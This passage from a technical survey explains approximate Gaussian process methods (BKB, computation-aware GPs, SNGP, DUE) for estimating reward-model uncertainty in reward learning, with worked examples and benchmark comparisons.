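Calandriello and colleagues designed BKB to search a fixed set of candidates for the one with the highest reward. In reward learning, the candidates could be a pool of a million episodes. BKB uses DTC's variance and picks its inducing points from the labelled episodes. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the predicted score $m(x)$ and the function variance $v(x)$ of every candidate, using the current inducing points.
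2. Ask the expert to score the candidate with the largest $m(x)+\beta\sqrt{v(x)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain candidates.
3. Discard the inducing points and draw new ones. Each labelled episode $x_i$ becomes an inducing point with probability $c\,v(x_i)/\sigma^2$, or for certain if this exceeds 1. The constant $c$ controls how many points we get.

Step 3 is more likely to pick labelled episodes that have few others near them. Suppose 999 labelled episodes lie at $x=0$ and one lies at $x=3$, with noise variance 0.1. If we picked 50 inducing points uniformly at random, we would miss the episode at $x=3$ in 95% of draws. The approximate variance there would then stay near 1, although the expert has scored that episode. The exact variance is 0.0001 at $x=0$ and 0.091 at $x=3$. With these values and $c=5$, each episode at $x=0$ becomes an inducing point with probability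 0.005, and the one at $x=3$ is certain to become one. On average, this gives six inducing points.

The same step fixes DTC's repeated querying of the same episode. BKB uses the variance from before the latest score, so an episode that was unfamiliar when the expert scored it has a ratio $v/\sigma^2$ near 10 and immediately becomes an inducing point.

### Effective dimension

The ratio $v(x_i)/\sigma^2$, with $v$ the exact variance, is the ridge leverage score of label $i$. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals the change in the predicted score at $x_i$ when we raise the label $y_i$ by one. The leverage scores add up to the effective dimension, which also determines how much variance random Fourier features lose:

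$$d=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{v(x_i)}{\sigma^2}=\mathrm{tr}\left[K(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\right]=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. The second equality holds because the posterior covariance of the labelled episodes' rewards is $\sigma^2K(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$. An eigenvalue adds almost 1 to $d$ if it is far above the noise variance and almost nothing if it is far below. For the squared exponential kernel with $D$ features, $d$ grows no faster than order $(\log n)^{D+1}$.

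*Faster Low-Rank Approximation and Kernel Ridge Regression via the Block-Nyström Method* (2025) credits Alaoui and Mahoney with discovering in 2015 that sampling by leverage scores gives strong guarantees in terms of the effective dimension. Earlier methods had mostly sampled uniformly. But exact leverage scores require the exact variances, which we are trying to avoid computing, so BKB instead uses its own approximate variances from the previous round.

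### The guarantee

Choose an accuracy $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and a failure probability $\delta$, and let $\alpha=(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if

$$c\ge\frac{6\alpha\log(4T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, in each of $T$ rounds and for every candidate $x$,

$$\frac{v(x)}{\alpha}\le v_{\text{BKB}}(x)\le\alpha\,v(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\le3\left(1+\frac{\kappa^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\alpha\,c\,d$$

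where $m$ is the number of inducing points and $\kappa^2$ is the largest prior variance of any candidate. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, the factor $\alpha$ is 3.

An error of up to a factor of 3 is small enough for the query rule that Daniel and colleagues used, which has a threshold of 0.069. In the ten-label example, the approximate variance is at most 0.03 at $x=0$, so the rule does not send familiar episodes to the expert. It is at least 0.21 at $x=1$ and at least 0.33 at $x=3$, so the rule sends both of those episodes to the expert. Ranking episodes requires more accuracy, because BKB can reverse the order of two episodes whose exact variances differ by a factor of nearly 9 if it overstates the smaller variance by a factor of 3 and understates the larger by the same factor.

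The bound covers unlabelled episodes as well as labelled ones, and the proof explains why. Let $\phi(x)$ be a vector of infinitely many features whose inner products equal the kernel exactly. The exact variance is then

$$v(x)=\sigma^2\,\phi(x)^\top A^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top+\sigma^2I$$

BKB projects the features of the labelled episodes onto the span of the inducing points' features, which replaces $A$ with an approximation $\tilde A$. The theorem's proof shows that $g^\top\tilde A g$ is within a factor $\alpha$ of $g^\top A g$ for every vector $g$, which implies that $g^\top\tilde A^{-1} g$ is within the same factor of $g^\top A^{-1} g$. Because this holds for every $g$, it also holds for the features $g=\phi(x)$ of an unlabelled episode.

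A weighted sum of rewards also corresponds to a vector $g$, so the same factor applies to the variance of an episode's total reward, a policy's average reward, and the difference between two policies. This requires the full DTC covariance between unlabelled inputs, including the residual part that some software omits.

Calandriello and colleagues distinguish two causes of variance starvation. The first is a fixed number of inducing points or features, which BKB avoids by adding inducing points as the effective dimension grows. The second is distance from the inducing points, which DTC's residual term corrects for. The way BKB samples inducing points then keeps the variance from being much too large near the labels. To illustrate both problems, they give BKB up to 215 labels on the left half of an interval and none on the right.

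### How many inducing points the theorem requires

With a few hundred labels, the theorem's constants are too large for BKB to save any computation. For $\varepsilon=1/2$, 200 rounds and a failure probability of 5%, $c$ must be at least 697. Every label with a leverage score above 0.0014 then becomes an inducing point. In practice this includes all the labels, so BKB becomes the exact process.

With 100,000 labelled steps and an effective dimension of 50, $c$ rises to about 1,140, and the expected number of inducing points is up to 57,000. With ten million labels and the same effective dimension, that number rises only to about 74,000. The proved saving therefore depends on having a very large and very repetitive label set. Tightening the factor from 3 to 1.1 would require a $c$ about 40 times larger.

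A much smaller $c$ may work well, but the proof does not cover it. In the example with 1,000 labels, $c=5$ leaves the cluster at $x=0$ without an inducing point in about 0.7% of draws. The variance there would then stay near 1, which would waste the expert's time but not make the model overconfident.

With $N$ candidates and $m$ inducing points, each round takes on the order of $Nm^2$ operations, as long as the candidates outnumber the labels. For a million candidates and 1,000 inducing points, a round takes under two minutes at ten billion operations a second. BKB redraws all the inducing points in every round. Keeping most of the old ones would be simpler, but Calandriello and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee would still hold, because the learner's queries depend on the earlier inducing points.

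With $\varepsilon=1/2$, the proved bound on the search's regret is only about $3\log T$ times the one for the exact method. The accuracy doesn't have to improve over time, because if a poor approximation makes the search pick a bad candidate too often, that candidate eventually becomes an inducing point and the approximation improves there.

### Computation-aware Gaussian processes

BKB can still understate the variance by a factor of $\alpha$, or by more if the sampling is unlucky. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that never understates the variance. The method replaces the $n$ scores with a smaller number $h$ of weighted sums of them, then applies exact inference to the sums.

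Let each column of the $n\times h$ matrix $W$ hold the weights for one sum. The sums $W^\top\mathbf{y}$ are noisy measurements of $W^\top\mathbf{f}$, where $\mathbf{f}$ is the vector of true rewards, and their noise has covariance $\sigma^2W^\top W$. Conditioning on them gives

$$m_{\text{CA}}(x)=\mathbf{k}(x)^\top C\,\mathbf{y},\qquad v_{\text{CA}}(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^\top C\,\mathbf{k}(x)$$

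$$C=W\left(W^\top(K+\sigma^2I)W\right)^{-1}W^\top$$

The only matrix to invert is $h\times h$. Since we can calculate the sums from the scores, the scores contain at least as much information. For Gaussian variables, extra information never raises the variance, so $v_{\text{CA}}(x)$ is never below the exact $v(x)$. Each additional sum lowers $v_{\text{CA}}(x)$ or leaves it unchanged, and with $n$ linearly independent sums it equals $v(x)$.

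This holds for any weights. The table shows the function variance in the ten-label example for three choices of a single sum.

| $x$ | Exact | Sum of all ten scores | One score only | Difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.666 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 1 |

The ten episodes share one reward, so summing their scores loses no information about it. The difference between two scores cancels the reward and leaves only noise, so using only that difference leaves the variance at its prior value.

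We can also use inducing points to set the weights. Each inducing point defines one weighted sum of the scores, in which a score's weight is the kernel value between its episode and the inducing point. In the earlier example, an SVGP with its only inducing point at $x=1$ and ten labels at $x=0$ gave a variance of 0.026 at $x=1$. With this method, the same inducing point only determines how to combine the scores and no longer stands in for the data. It gives all ten scores the same weight, which yields the exact variance of 0.636.

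The argument about information also applies to any weighted sum of rewards, so the approximate variances of episode totals and policy averages are also never below their exact values. Wenger and colleagues add that we can use Matheron's rule to draw whole reward functions from this posterior. To do this, we replace $(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$ with $C$ in the rule's correction.

### Limited data and limited computation

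We can split the variance into two parts:

$$v_{\text{CA}}(x)=v(x)+\mathbf{k}(x)^\top\left[(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}-C\right]\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The first part is the exact variance, which comes from limited data and shrinks as we add labels. The second part comes from limited computation. It measures how uncertain we are about the exact predicted score when we know only the $h$ sums, and it shrinks as we compute more of them.

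Wenger and colleagues derive the second part from the system of linear equations that must be solved for the exact prediction. They treat the unknown solution as a random variable and update its distribution after each step of the computation. *Affine Tracing* (2026) describes this as an emerging use of probabilistic linear solvers, which solve linear equations and quantify the uncertainty in the solution.

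Suppose the expert has scored ten episodes at $x=0$ and ten at $x=3$, and we keep only the sum of all 20 scores. The exact variance at $x=0$ is 0.01, but the computation-aware variance is 0.50, and almost all of it comes from limited computation. The sum gives the overall average score but not the average for each group. If we keep a separate sum for each group, the variance returns to 0.01.

Far from all labelled episodes, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ goes to zero, and so does the second part. The extra variance therefore affects episodes in or near the labelled region, and the model's variance for unfamiliar behaviour matches that of the exact process.

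This extra variance can mislead a learner that chooses queries by variance. With the single sum in the example, Daniel and colleagues' rule would send more episodes from $x=0$ to the expert, although the expert has already scored ten of them. The formula for $v_{\text{CA}}$ gives the total variance with little computation, but separating the part due to limited data from the part due to limited computation requires the exact inverse we were trying to avoid. A practical test is to add more sums before asking the expert. If the variance drops, it was high because of limited computation.

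### Variance as worst-case error

The guarantee also has a reading that does not involve probability. Each kernel defines a norm on functions, which is larger for functions that are large or vary quickly compared with what the kernel expects. Take any function $g$ that generates the scores, and let $B$ be its norm under the kernel with the noise variance added. Wenger and colleagues prove that at any unlabelled input

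$$|g(x)-m_{\text{CA}}(x)|\le B\sqrt{v_{\text{CA}}(x)+\sigma^2}$$

and that some function of norm $B$ attains the bound. The exact process has the same property with its own mean and variance. A second bound covers only the error due to computation: the distance from the exact predicted score is at most $B$ times the square root of the computational part of the variance.

We can check the second bound on the two groups. Suppose all ten scores at $x=0$ are 1 and all ten at $x=3$ are −1. They sum to zero, so the model predicts zero everywhere, whereas the exact prediction at $x=0$ is 0.99. The smallest norm of any function that fits these scores is 1.41, and the computational standard deviation is 0.70. Their product is 0.99, which equals the model's error at $x=0$, so this is the worst case the bound allows.

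We can use either bound as an absolute limit only if we know $B$ for the true reward, and usually we don't. The bounds still show that the variance accounts for the error of the approximate prediction. An SVGP has no such guarantee for functions from the original kernel.

### Choosing the sums

For fixed hyperparameters, the most informative sums use the leading eigenvectors of $K$ as weights, but finding these eigenvectors takes about as long as exact inference. The 2022 version can approximate them in order $n^2h$ operations with conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method for solving linear equations. For 100,000 labelled steps and 512 sums, this takes about nine minutes at ten billion operations a second, compared with nine hours for the exact method.

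Wenger and colleagues (2024) divide the labels into $h$ blocks and form one weighted sum from each, so they have only $n$ weights to learn together with the hyperparameters. They describe the method as linear in the number of labels, which assumes that the hardware handles the blocks in parallel. The total number of kernel evaluations still grows as $n^2$.

The training objective also matters. In their tests, maximising the marginal likelihood of the $h$ sums badly overestimated the noise, because this objective rewards a good fit only to the sums. They instead use a variational lower bound, which penalises errors on every individual score.

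Scoring a million unlabelled steps against 100,000 labelled ones takes about two minutes with 512 sums, similar to an SVGP with 1,000 inducing points. The method doesn't help when the expert scores whole episodes and we sum the kernel over steps, because we still have to compare each unlabelled episode with every labelled step. That takes 14 hours for the pool, as in the exact method.

### Benchmarks against SVGP

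Wenger and colleagues first compared an SVGP with the inducing-point version of their computation-aware method in 2022. Both used the same randomly placed inducing points and hyperparameters tuned for the SVGP. On data sets with about 5,000 to 57,000 training cases, the computation-aware method had lower test error and better log likelihood once there were more than a few inducing points. It also took more computation, so the comparison shows only that the same inducing points can give better predictions when more computation is used.

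The 2024 comparison is fairer, because the running times were similar on most data sets. The SVGP had 1,024 inducing points, and the computation-aware process had 512 sums. The table gives the average negative log likelihood on held-out cases (lower is better). "Closed-form bound" means Titsias's method, which was impractical on the two largest data sets.

| Data set | Training cases | Exact | Closed-form bound | SVGP | Computation-aware |
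|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | 5,288 | −3.645 | −3.245 | −2.858 | −3.449 |
| Bike | 15,642 | −3.472 | −3.017 | −2.256 | −2.438 |
| Protein | 41,157 | – | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| KEGGu | 57,248 | – | −0.712 | −0.710 | −0.694 |
| Road | 391,387 | – | – | 0.149 | −0.291 |
| Power | 1,844,352 | – | – | −2.104 | −2.103 |

The largest gain in log likelihood over SVGP on the big data sets is 0.44 nats, on the road data, which have only two input features. The typical prediction error there also fell, from 0.277 to 0.159. For a model with constant, well-calibrated error bars, that drop alone would improve the log likelihood by about 0.56 nats, so the road result is evidence that the predictions improved but not that the variances did.

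On the power data, the two methods tied on log likelihood and had nearly equal errors. The computation-aware process had better coverage: the share of test outcomes inside its 95% intervals was closer to 95%. Wenger and colleagues suspect that their method tends to overestimate variance and SVGP to underestimate it. The coverage measure can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. It was also computed from the predictive variance on randomly held-out cases, which resemble the training cases. The evidence for episodes from a changed policy therefore comes from the theorem.

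On the bike data, 512 sums were too few for 15,642 labels. The method was about one nat per case worse than the exact process, and also clearly worse than the closed-form bound with 1,024 inducing points.

### Bounds on the predicted score and standard deviation

Huggins, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Inference with Finite-data Mean and Variance Guarantees*, keep DTC's approximation but change how training places the inducing points. They argue that the KL divergence is a poor objective because it can be moderate even when the error is large. They construct two Gaussians with a divergence of 5 nats whose means are 148 of the approximation's standard deviations apart.

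The means are less than one *exact* standard deviation apart, and the ratio is so large because the approximate variance is 22,000 times too small. In the same construction, the variance is 7.4 times too small at a divergence of 1 nat and 18% too small at 0.1 nats. This is consistent with the 0.1-nat limit in Burt and colleagues' theorem.

Huggins and colleagues replace the KL divergence with their preconditioned Fisher divergence. It compares the slopes of the log densities of the approximate and exact posteriors, averaged over a rough posterior that we can get from a random subset of the labels. Slopes don't depend on a density's normalising constant, which is the part of the exact posterior that is hard to compute. The divergence also multiplies the slopes by the approximate posterior's covariance, because otherwise the bound can become arbitrarily loose as the noise shrinks.

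Multiplying this divergence by a constant that depends on the rough posterior gives $\eta$. For a kernel with unit variance, the predicted score at any input is within $\eta$ of the exact one, and the function standard deviation is within $\sqrt6\,\eta$, or about $2.45\eta$. Since the bound is additive, it is most useful where the exact variance is large. With $\eta=0.1$, the bound allows an error of up to 0.245 in the standard deviation. An unfamiliar episode with an exact standard deviation of 1 therefore gets at least 0.755, which is a variance of at least 0.57, while a familiar episode with an exact standard deviation of 0.1 could get anything from 0 to 0.345.

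Huggins and colleagues acknowledge that $\eta$ is hard to compute. Training can lower the divergence in order $nm^2$ operations, because the part that is slow to compute doesn't depend on the inducing points. But we usually can't calculate the resulting $\eta$, so we don't know how large the remaining error might be.

The tests used one artificial and five real data sets, with 1,000 to 8,000 training cases and fixed hyperparameters. The method's means and standard deviations were about as close to the exact ones as those from variational training. With many inducing points, variational training was more accurate, but on average it took 4.5 times as long. The subset of regressors did surprisingly well on standard deviations, probably because the test cases were held out from the same data sets, where its variance collapse rarely shows.

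Huggins and colleagues also point out that a function drawn from a Gaussian process almost always has an infinite norm under the process's kernel. This limits the worst-case interpretation of the computation-aware variance, because no finite $B$ bounds the norm of a reward function drawn from the prior.

### What the guarantees assume

Like Burt and colleagues' certificate, all these bounds compare an approximation only with the exact process for the same kernel and hyperparameters, so they do not protect against a wrong lengthscale. In a small example in the 2024 paper, even the exact process failed to learn the hyperparameters that generated the data, although the computation-aware versions came much closer than SVGP.

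BKB's variance doesn't depend on the expert's scores, so its factor of $\alpha$ holds for any kind of noise in them. Its regret bound, however, requires errors with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. An expert who occasionally types 100 instead of 10 breaks that assumption, and the predicted scores can be far off while the variance stays small.

Chowdhury and Gopalan address this by combining BKB's sampling with a more robust prediction. The approximate model estimates the weight of each of its $m$ features as a weighted sum of scores. They drop any term in these sums that exceeds a threshold, and widen the confidence intervals to allow for the bias this causes. For the squared exponential kernel, the resulting regret is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

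Computation-aware Gaussian processes need Gaussian noise for their closed-form posterior, and Wenger and colleagues leave other kinds of answer to future work. A comparison between two episodes meets this requirement if we treat it as a noisy measurement of the difference in reward, as Lindner and colleagues do, but pass/fail marks do not. The 2024 version also can't train on minibatches, so with over a million labels it needs more memory than SVGP.

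If the budget is too small, the computation-aware variance can be useless for choosing between familiar and unfamiliar episodes. With the two groups and a single sum, the adversarial discount with $\beta=0.5$ would subtract 0.50 from the score of an episode at $x=0$, compared with 0.01 under the exact process. A policy trained on these scores would have less incentive to stay with behaviour the expert has already approved.

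## Inducing points and random features on neural network representations

The guarantees for BKB and computation-aware Gaussian processes compare an approximation with the exact process for the same kernel. So far, the kernel has compared short lists of behaviour features, but such lists are hard to write for a video of a robot hand or a page of text. The usual solution is to pass each episode $x$ through a neural network and apply the kernel to the network's internal representation $h(x)$, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An episode is then far from the labelled episodes only if its representation is far from theirs.

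Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) put random Fourier features on the last layer of a neural network in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, and call the result a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) instead use variational inducing points, as in SVGP, for their deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) model in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Both designs also constrain the network, because a good last layer can't make up for a bad representation.

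### Feature collapse

Suppose the expert has scored ten videos of firm grips, and the network's representation captures only how far the fingers close. A new policy crushes the box with its fingers closed just as far, so its videos get the same representation as the firm grips. The exact Gaussian process then predicts a score for them equal to 99% of the firm grips' average label, with a function variance of 0.010, as if the expert had scored the crushing behaviour ten times.

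This is called feature collapse, where the network maps different inputs to the same representation. Every variance formula depends on the episode only through $h(x)$, so no treatment of the last layer can raise the variance of the crushed box without also raising that of the firm grip. The guarantees for BKB and computation-aware processes still hold but don't help, because the exact process is wrong in the same way.

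Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that training can encourage collapse in deep kernel learning, which trains the network and the Gaussian process together on the marginal likelihood or a lower bound on it. The term $-\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma^2I|$ in the log marginal likelihood increases as the labelled episodes become more correlated. Suppose ten labelled episodes all have the average score, so their centred scores are zero and any representation fits them perfectly. With noise variance 0.1, this term is −0.5 if their representations are far apart and 9.2 if the network maps all ten to one point, so collapse raises the log marginal likelihood by 9.7 nats.

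This objective contains only labelled episodes, so it gives the network no incentive to keep unlabelled episodes apart from them. In a two-dimensional illustration with two clusters of training data, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and it mapped a point far from both clusters to the same place as one of them.

### SNGP's output layer

SNGP applies the random-phase version of Fourier features to the representation, and keeps the frequencies $W$ and phases $b$ fixed during training:

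$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\left(W\,h(x)+b\right)$$

The output is $\phi(x)^\top\boldsymbol\beta$, with the usual prior on the weights $\boldsymbol\beta$. For pass/fail answers, a logistic function turns the output into a probability. Ordinary minibatch training adjusts $\boldsymbol\beta$ and the network together. A final pass over the labels then adds up the inverse covariance of the weights, which gives the function variance:

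$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top,\qquad v(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that labelled episode $i$ passes. This is a Laplace approximation for the last layer alone, and it treats the rest of the network as known. With numerical scores, $1/\sigma^2$ replaces $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the formula becomes the standard one for random Fourier features. With the usual 1,024 features, each variance takes about a million operations.

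Two details of the published method affect the variance. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues replace the sum with a moving average over minibatches, which settles near the contribution of a single batch. With 200 labels and batches of 32, this understates the information in the labels by a factor of about six. They also describe the exact sum, which is better for reward learning. A longer paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), omits the noise variance from its regression formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. In the ten-label example, where the noise variance is 0.1, the function variance at $x=0$ would then be 0.091 instead of 0.010.

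### What spectral normalisation guarantees

To keep different inputs apart, both designs require constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, both above zero, such that for any two inputs

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_2\|x-x'\|$$

The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from moving the representation a long way.

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which compute $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is learned. Suppose that in every block, $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ are at most $\alpha\|x-x'\|$ apart, with $\alpha<1$. Adding $g$ then changes the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction $\alpha$, so after $L$ blocks the condition holds with $L_1=(1-\alpha)^L$ and $L_2=(1+\alpha)^L$.

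SNGP and DUE limit $\alpha$ with spectral normalisation. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a distance. After each training step, spectral normalisation estimates this value and, if it exceeds a limit $c$, scales the matrix down so that the value equals $c$. Standard activation functions don't stretch distances, so $\alpha$ is then at most $c$ for a block with one weight matrix.

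The lower bound weakens quickly with depth. The table assumes 12 blocks and an episode that starts ten lengthscales away from the ten labels, with the same lengthscale for inputs and representations.

| $\alpha$ | Smallest possible distance after 12 blocks, in lengthscales | Lowest function variance the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.9997 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
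| 0.95 | $2\times10^{-15}$ | 0.010 |

A network reaches the third row if every block subtracts half of some input feature, which could happen when that feature doesn't help predict the labels.

In practice the limits are much looser. Liu and colleagues used $c=6$ for their image network because tighter limits on convolutional layers reduced its accuracy, and van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1, a block can cancel its input completely, so there is no lower bound. The software library *probly* (2026) still sets the limit to 6. For the language model BERT, Liu and colleagues used 0.95 but limited only the norm of a final dense layer with no skip connection, which stops that layer from stretching distances but not from shrinking them. They left the other layers alone because they thought pretraining already made BERT's representation preserve distances well enough.

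The proof also requires the representation to have at least as many dimensions as the input, whereas most networks compress their inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* accepts that strict distance preservation is impossible and probably undesirable, since a network that can't discard anything generalises poorly. Even a perfect guarantee would preserve the wrong distance, because spectral norms control Euclidean distance between inputs. Dimming the lights can change that distance more than crushing the box does, since dimming changes every pixel and crushing may change only a few hundred.

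Spectral normalisation therefore limits how far each normalised layer can stretch distances, but at the published settings it does not guarantee that the network represents unfamiliar behaviour far from the labelled episodes. Experiments are needed to determine whether it helps anyway.

### DUE

DUE puts an SVGP on the representation and trains the network and the SVGP together on the variational bound. The inducing points lie in the representation space, so they don't have to correspond to real episodes. They start at cluster centres of the representations of a random subset of the training data, and the lengthscale starts at the average distance between those representations. Unlike SNGP, DUE also applies spectral normalisation to batch normalisation layers. In image networks trained without this normalisation, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers could stretch distances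 by a factor of up to about 12.

Initialising the inducing points from labelled data avoids the overconfidence that comes from choosing them by clustering the unlabelled pool. But the representations change during training and the inducing points have to change with them, so the residual variance of the labelled episodes is still worth checking afterwards.

With 50,000 training images in ten classes, using more than ten inducing points didn't improve accuracy or log likelihood. Ten were enough because the network clusters the images by class. A reward model has to distinguish degrees of success within a class, so it will probably need more inducing points.

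DUE's advantage over random features appears with many labels. On a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 labels, but with a million it was as narrow as where there was data, which is another case of variance starvation. DUE's uncertainty in the gap stayed about the same. With 200 labels and 1,024 random features, at most a fifth of the variance is lost on average, so this advantage matters little in a small project.

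### The out-of-distribution tests

Both papers trained an image classifier, a Wide ResNet, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photos. They tested whether its uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 test photos from pictures of house numbers (SVHN). Liu and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. SNGP reached 0.990, compared with 0.781 for a plain network, 0.964 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.976 for SNGP's output layer without spectral normalisation. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from the similar photos of CIFAR-100, the scores were, in the same order, 0.905, 0.835, 0.888 and 0.887. These results suggested that the output layer and spectral normalisation were both useful.

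The later papers use AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so chance is 0.5. The table shows their results on the house numbers.

| Method | Van Amersfoort and colleagues | 2022 SNGP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.932 | 0.946 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.960 |
| SNGP without spectral normalisation | – | 0.964 |
| DUE | 0.958 | – |
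| Ensemble | 0.967 (5 networks) | 0.947 (10 networks) |

The 2022 paper corrects the earlier result. Spectral normalisation made no clear difference on the house numbers or on CIFAR-100, where the versions with and without it both scored 0.902. SNGP's score differs by 0.020 between the two papers, which is more than DUE's 0.018 lead over it, so we can't tell from the table which design is better.

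Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute a much larger effect to their constraints. An earlier deep kernel method scored 0.498, no better than chance, on a network without the constraints and 0.959 on one with them. But the unconstrained network was a VGG-19, which has no skip connections, so the comparison changed the architecture as well as the normalisation. A Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation scored 0.964 in the 2022 paper, so the architecture may explain most of the improvement.

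Spectral normalisation did help on text. Liu and colleagues trained BERT to recognise 150 kinds of chatbot request and tested how well it could tell these from requests of other kinds. SNGP scored an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.941 without spectral normalisation and 0.897 for the plain model. The distance condition can't explain this gain, because the only layer they normalised has no skip connection.

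The 2022 paper also includes a test that resembles a changing policy. A network trained on ten classes of bacteria had to detect gene sequences from 60 classes discovered in later years. SNGP was the best single model, but it scored only 0.672, compared with 0.640 for a plain network, and would still miss many of the new sequences.

DUE's most relevant test for reward learning used about 750 cases from a medical study. The model predicted how much each person would benefit from a treatment and referred the cases with the most uncertain predictions to an expert. Referring the most uncertain 10% left an average error of 0.48 on the rest, compared with 0.91 when it referred 10% at random. An ensemble of five networks had errors of 0.76 and 1.14, respectively. In a version with shifted inputs, DUE referred half the cases, and its error was 1.05 instead of 1.63.

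### Newer evidence and remedies

A model can detect unfamiliar images if its variance is higher on them, even if that variance is the wrong size. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, therefore built 13 data sets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, for which they could compute the correct uncertainty. Of 17 methods, SNGP and variational latent Gaussian processes came closest to it. This is better evidence for SNGP's output layer than the image tests are. However, the inputs were columns of tables, so the result is only weak evidence about collapse in networks for images or text.

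Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid spectral normalisation by attaching the Gaussian process to an earlier layer of a trained network, because collapse often happens in the last layers. For each layer, they measure the share of the representations' variance that lies within classes. Among the layers where this share exceeds 0.2, they choose the one that best separates the classes. They report that this matches or beats methods that require retraining, even on a network without skip connections. A reward learner could treat bands of similar scores as classes. The measure uses only labelled episodes, so it can't show that a crushed box keeps a distinct representation, but an earlier layer has discarded less of the information needed to distinguish it.

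Data augmentation trains the network on distorted copies of its inputs and so helps it learn which differences matter. In the 2022 SNGP paper, augmentation raised the AUROC of the version without spectral normalisation from 0.964 to 0.978 on the house numbers and from 0.902 to 0.927 on CIFAR-100. Adding spectral normalisation to augmentation brought no further gain.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but notes that it misses the uncertainty that arises when different networks fit the data equally well. One such network might distinguish a crushed box from a firm grip while another does not, and an ensemble can reveal this disagreement. Combining several SNGPs raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.902 to 0.920.

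With a few hundred numerical labels, we need neither approximation once the network is fixed. We can discard the last layer, compute $h(x)$ for every episode and run the exact Gaussian process on these representations. With 200 labels, this only requires factoring a 200-by-200 matrix. It also makes sense to take the representation from a network pretrained on other data instead of training one on 200 scores. The scores then can't cause the collapse, although pretraining may have discarded something the expert cares about.

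### SNGP in a reward model

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use SNGP to decide when to send a language reward model's comparisons to a stronger model. Their reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, takes a prompt with two responses and predicts which one people prefer. They trained it on 6,766 pairs for two passes, then froze it and used a third pass to compute $\Sigma$. Pairs with a variance above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more accurate model that stands in for the expert. On two benchmarks, they compared this method with sending the same number of random pairs.

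| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The variance clearly carries useful information, and it was higher on average for the benchmarks than for the training data. The SNGP layer reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But random choice is a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues did not test sending a better judge the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to one half, which would need no Gaussian process. They argue that such pairs are often matters of taste, on which a better judge helps little.

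The evidence from policy training is weaker. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random and 28.1% with no judge. With about 6% sent, random choice gave 26.5%, which is lower than with no judge, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

Xu and colleagues model pairs of responses because comparisons determine a response's reward only up to a constant for each prompt, which they say makes the uncertainty of single rewards ill-defined. A Gaussian process on single responses avoids this problem if we use only the variance of the difference between two rewards, where the constant cancels. It also handles near-duplicates better, because it gives the difference between two almost identical responses a variance close to zero, even if both are unfamiliar, whereas a model that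 takes the pair as one input may give it a high variance, which would waste a call to the judge.

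## Approximate Gaussian processes in published reward learners

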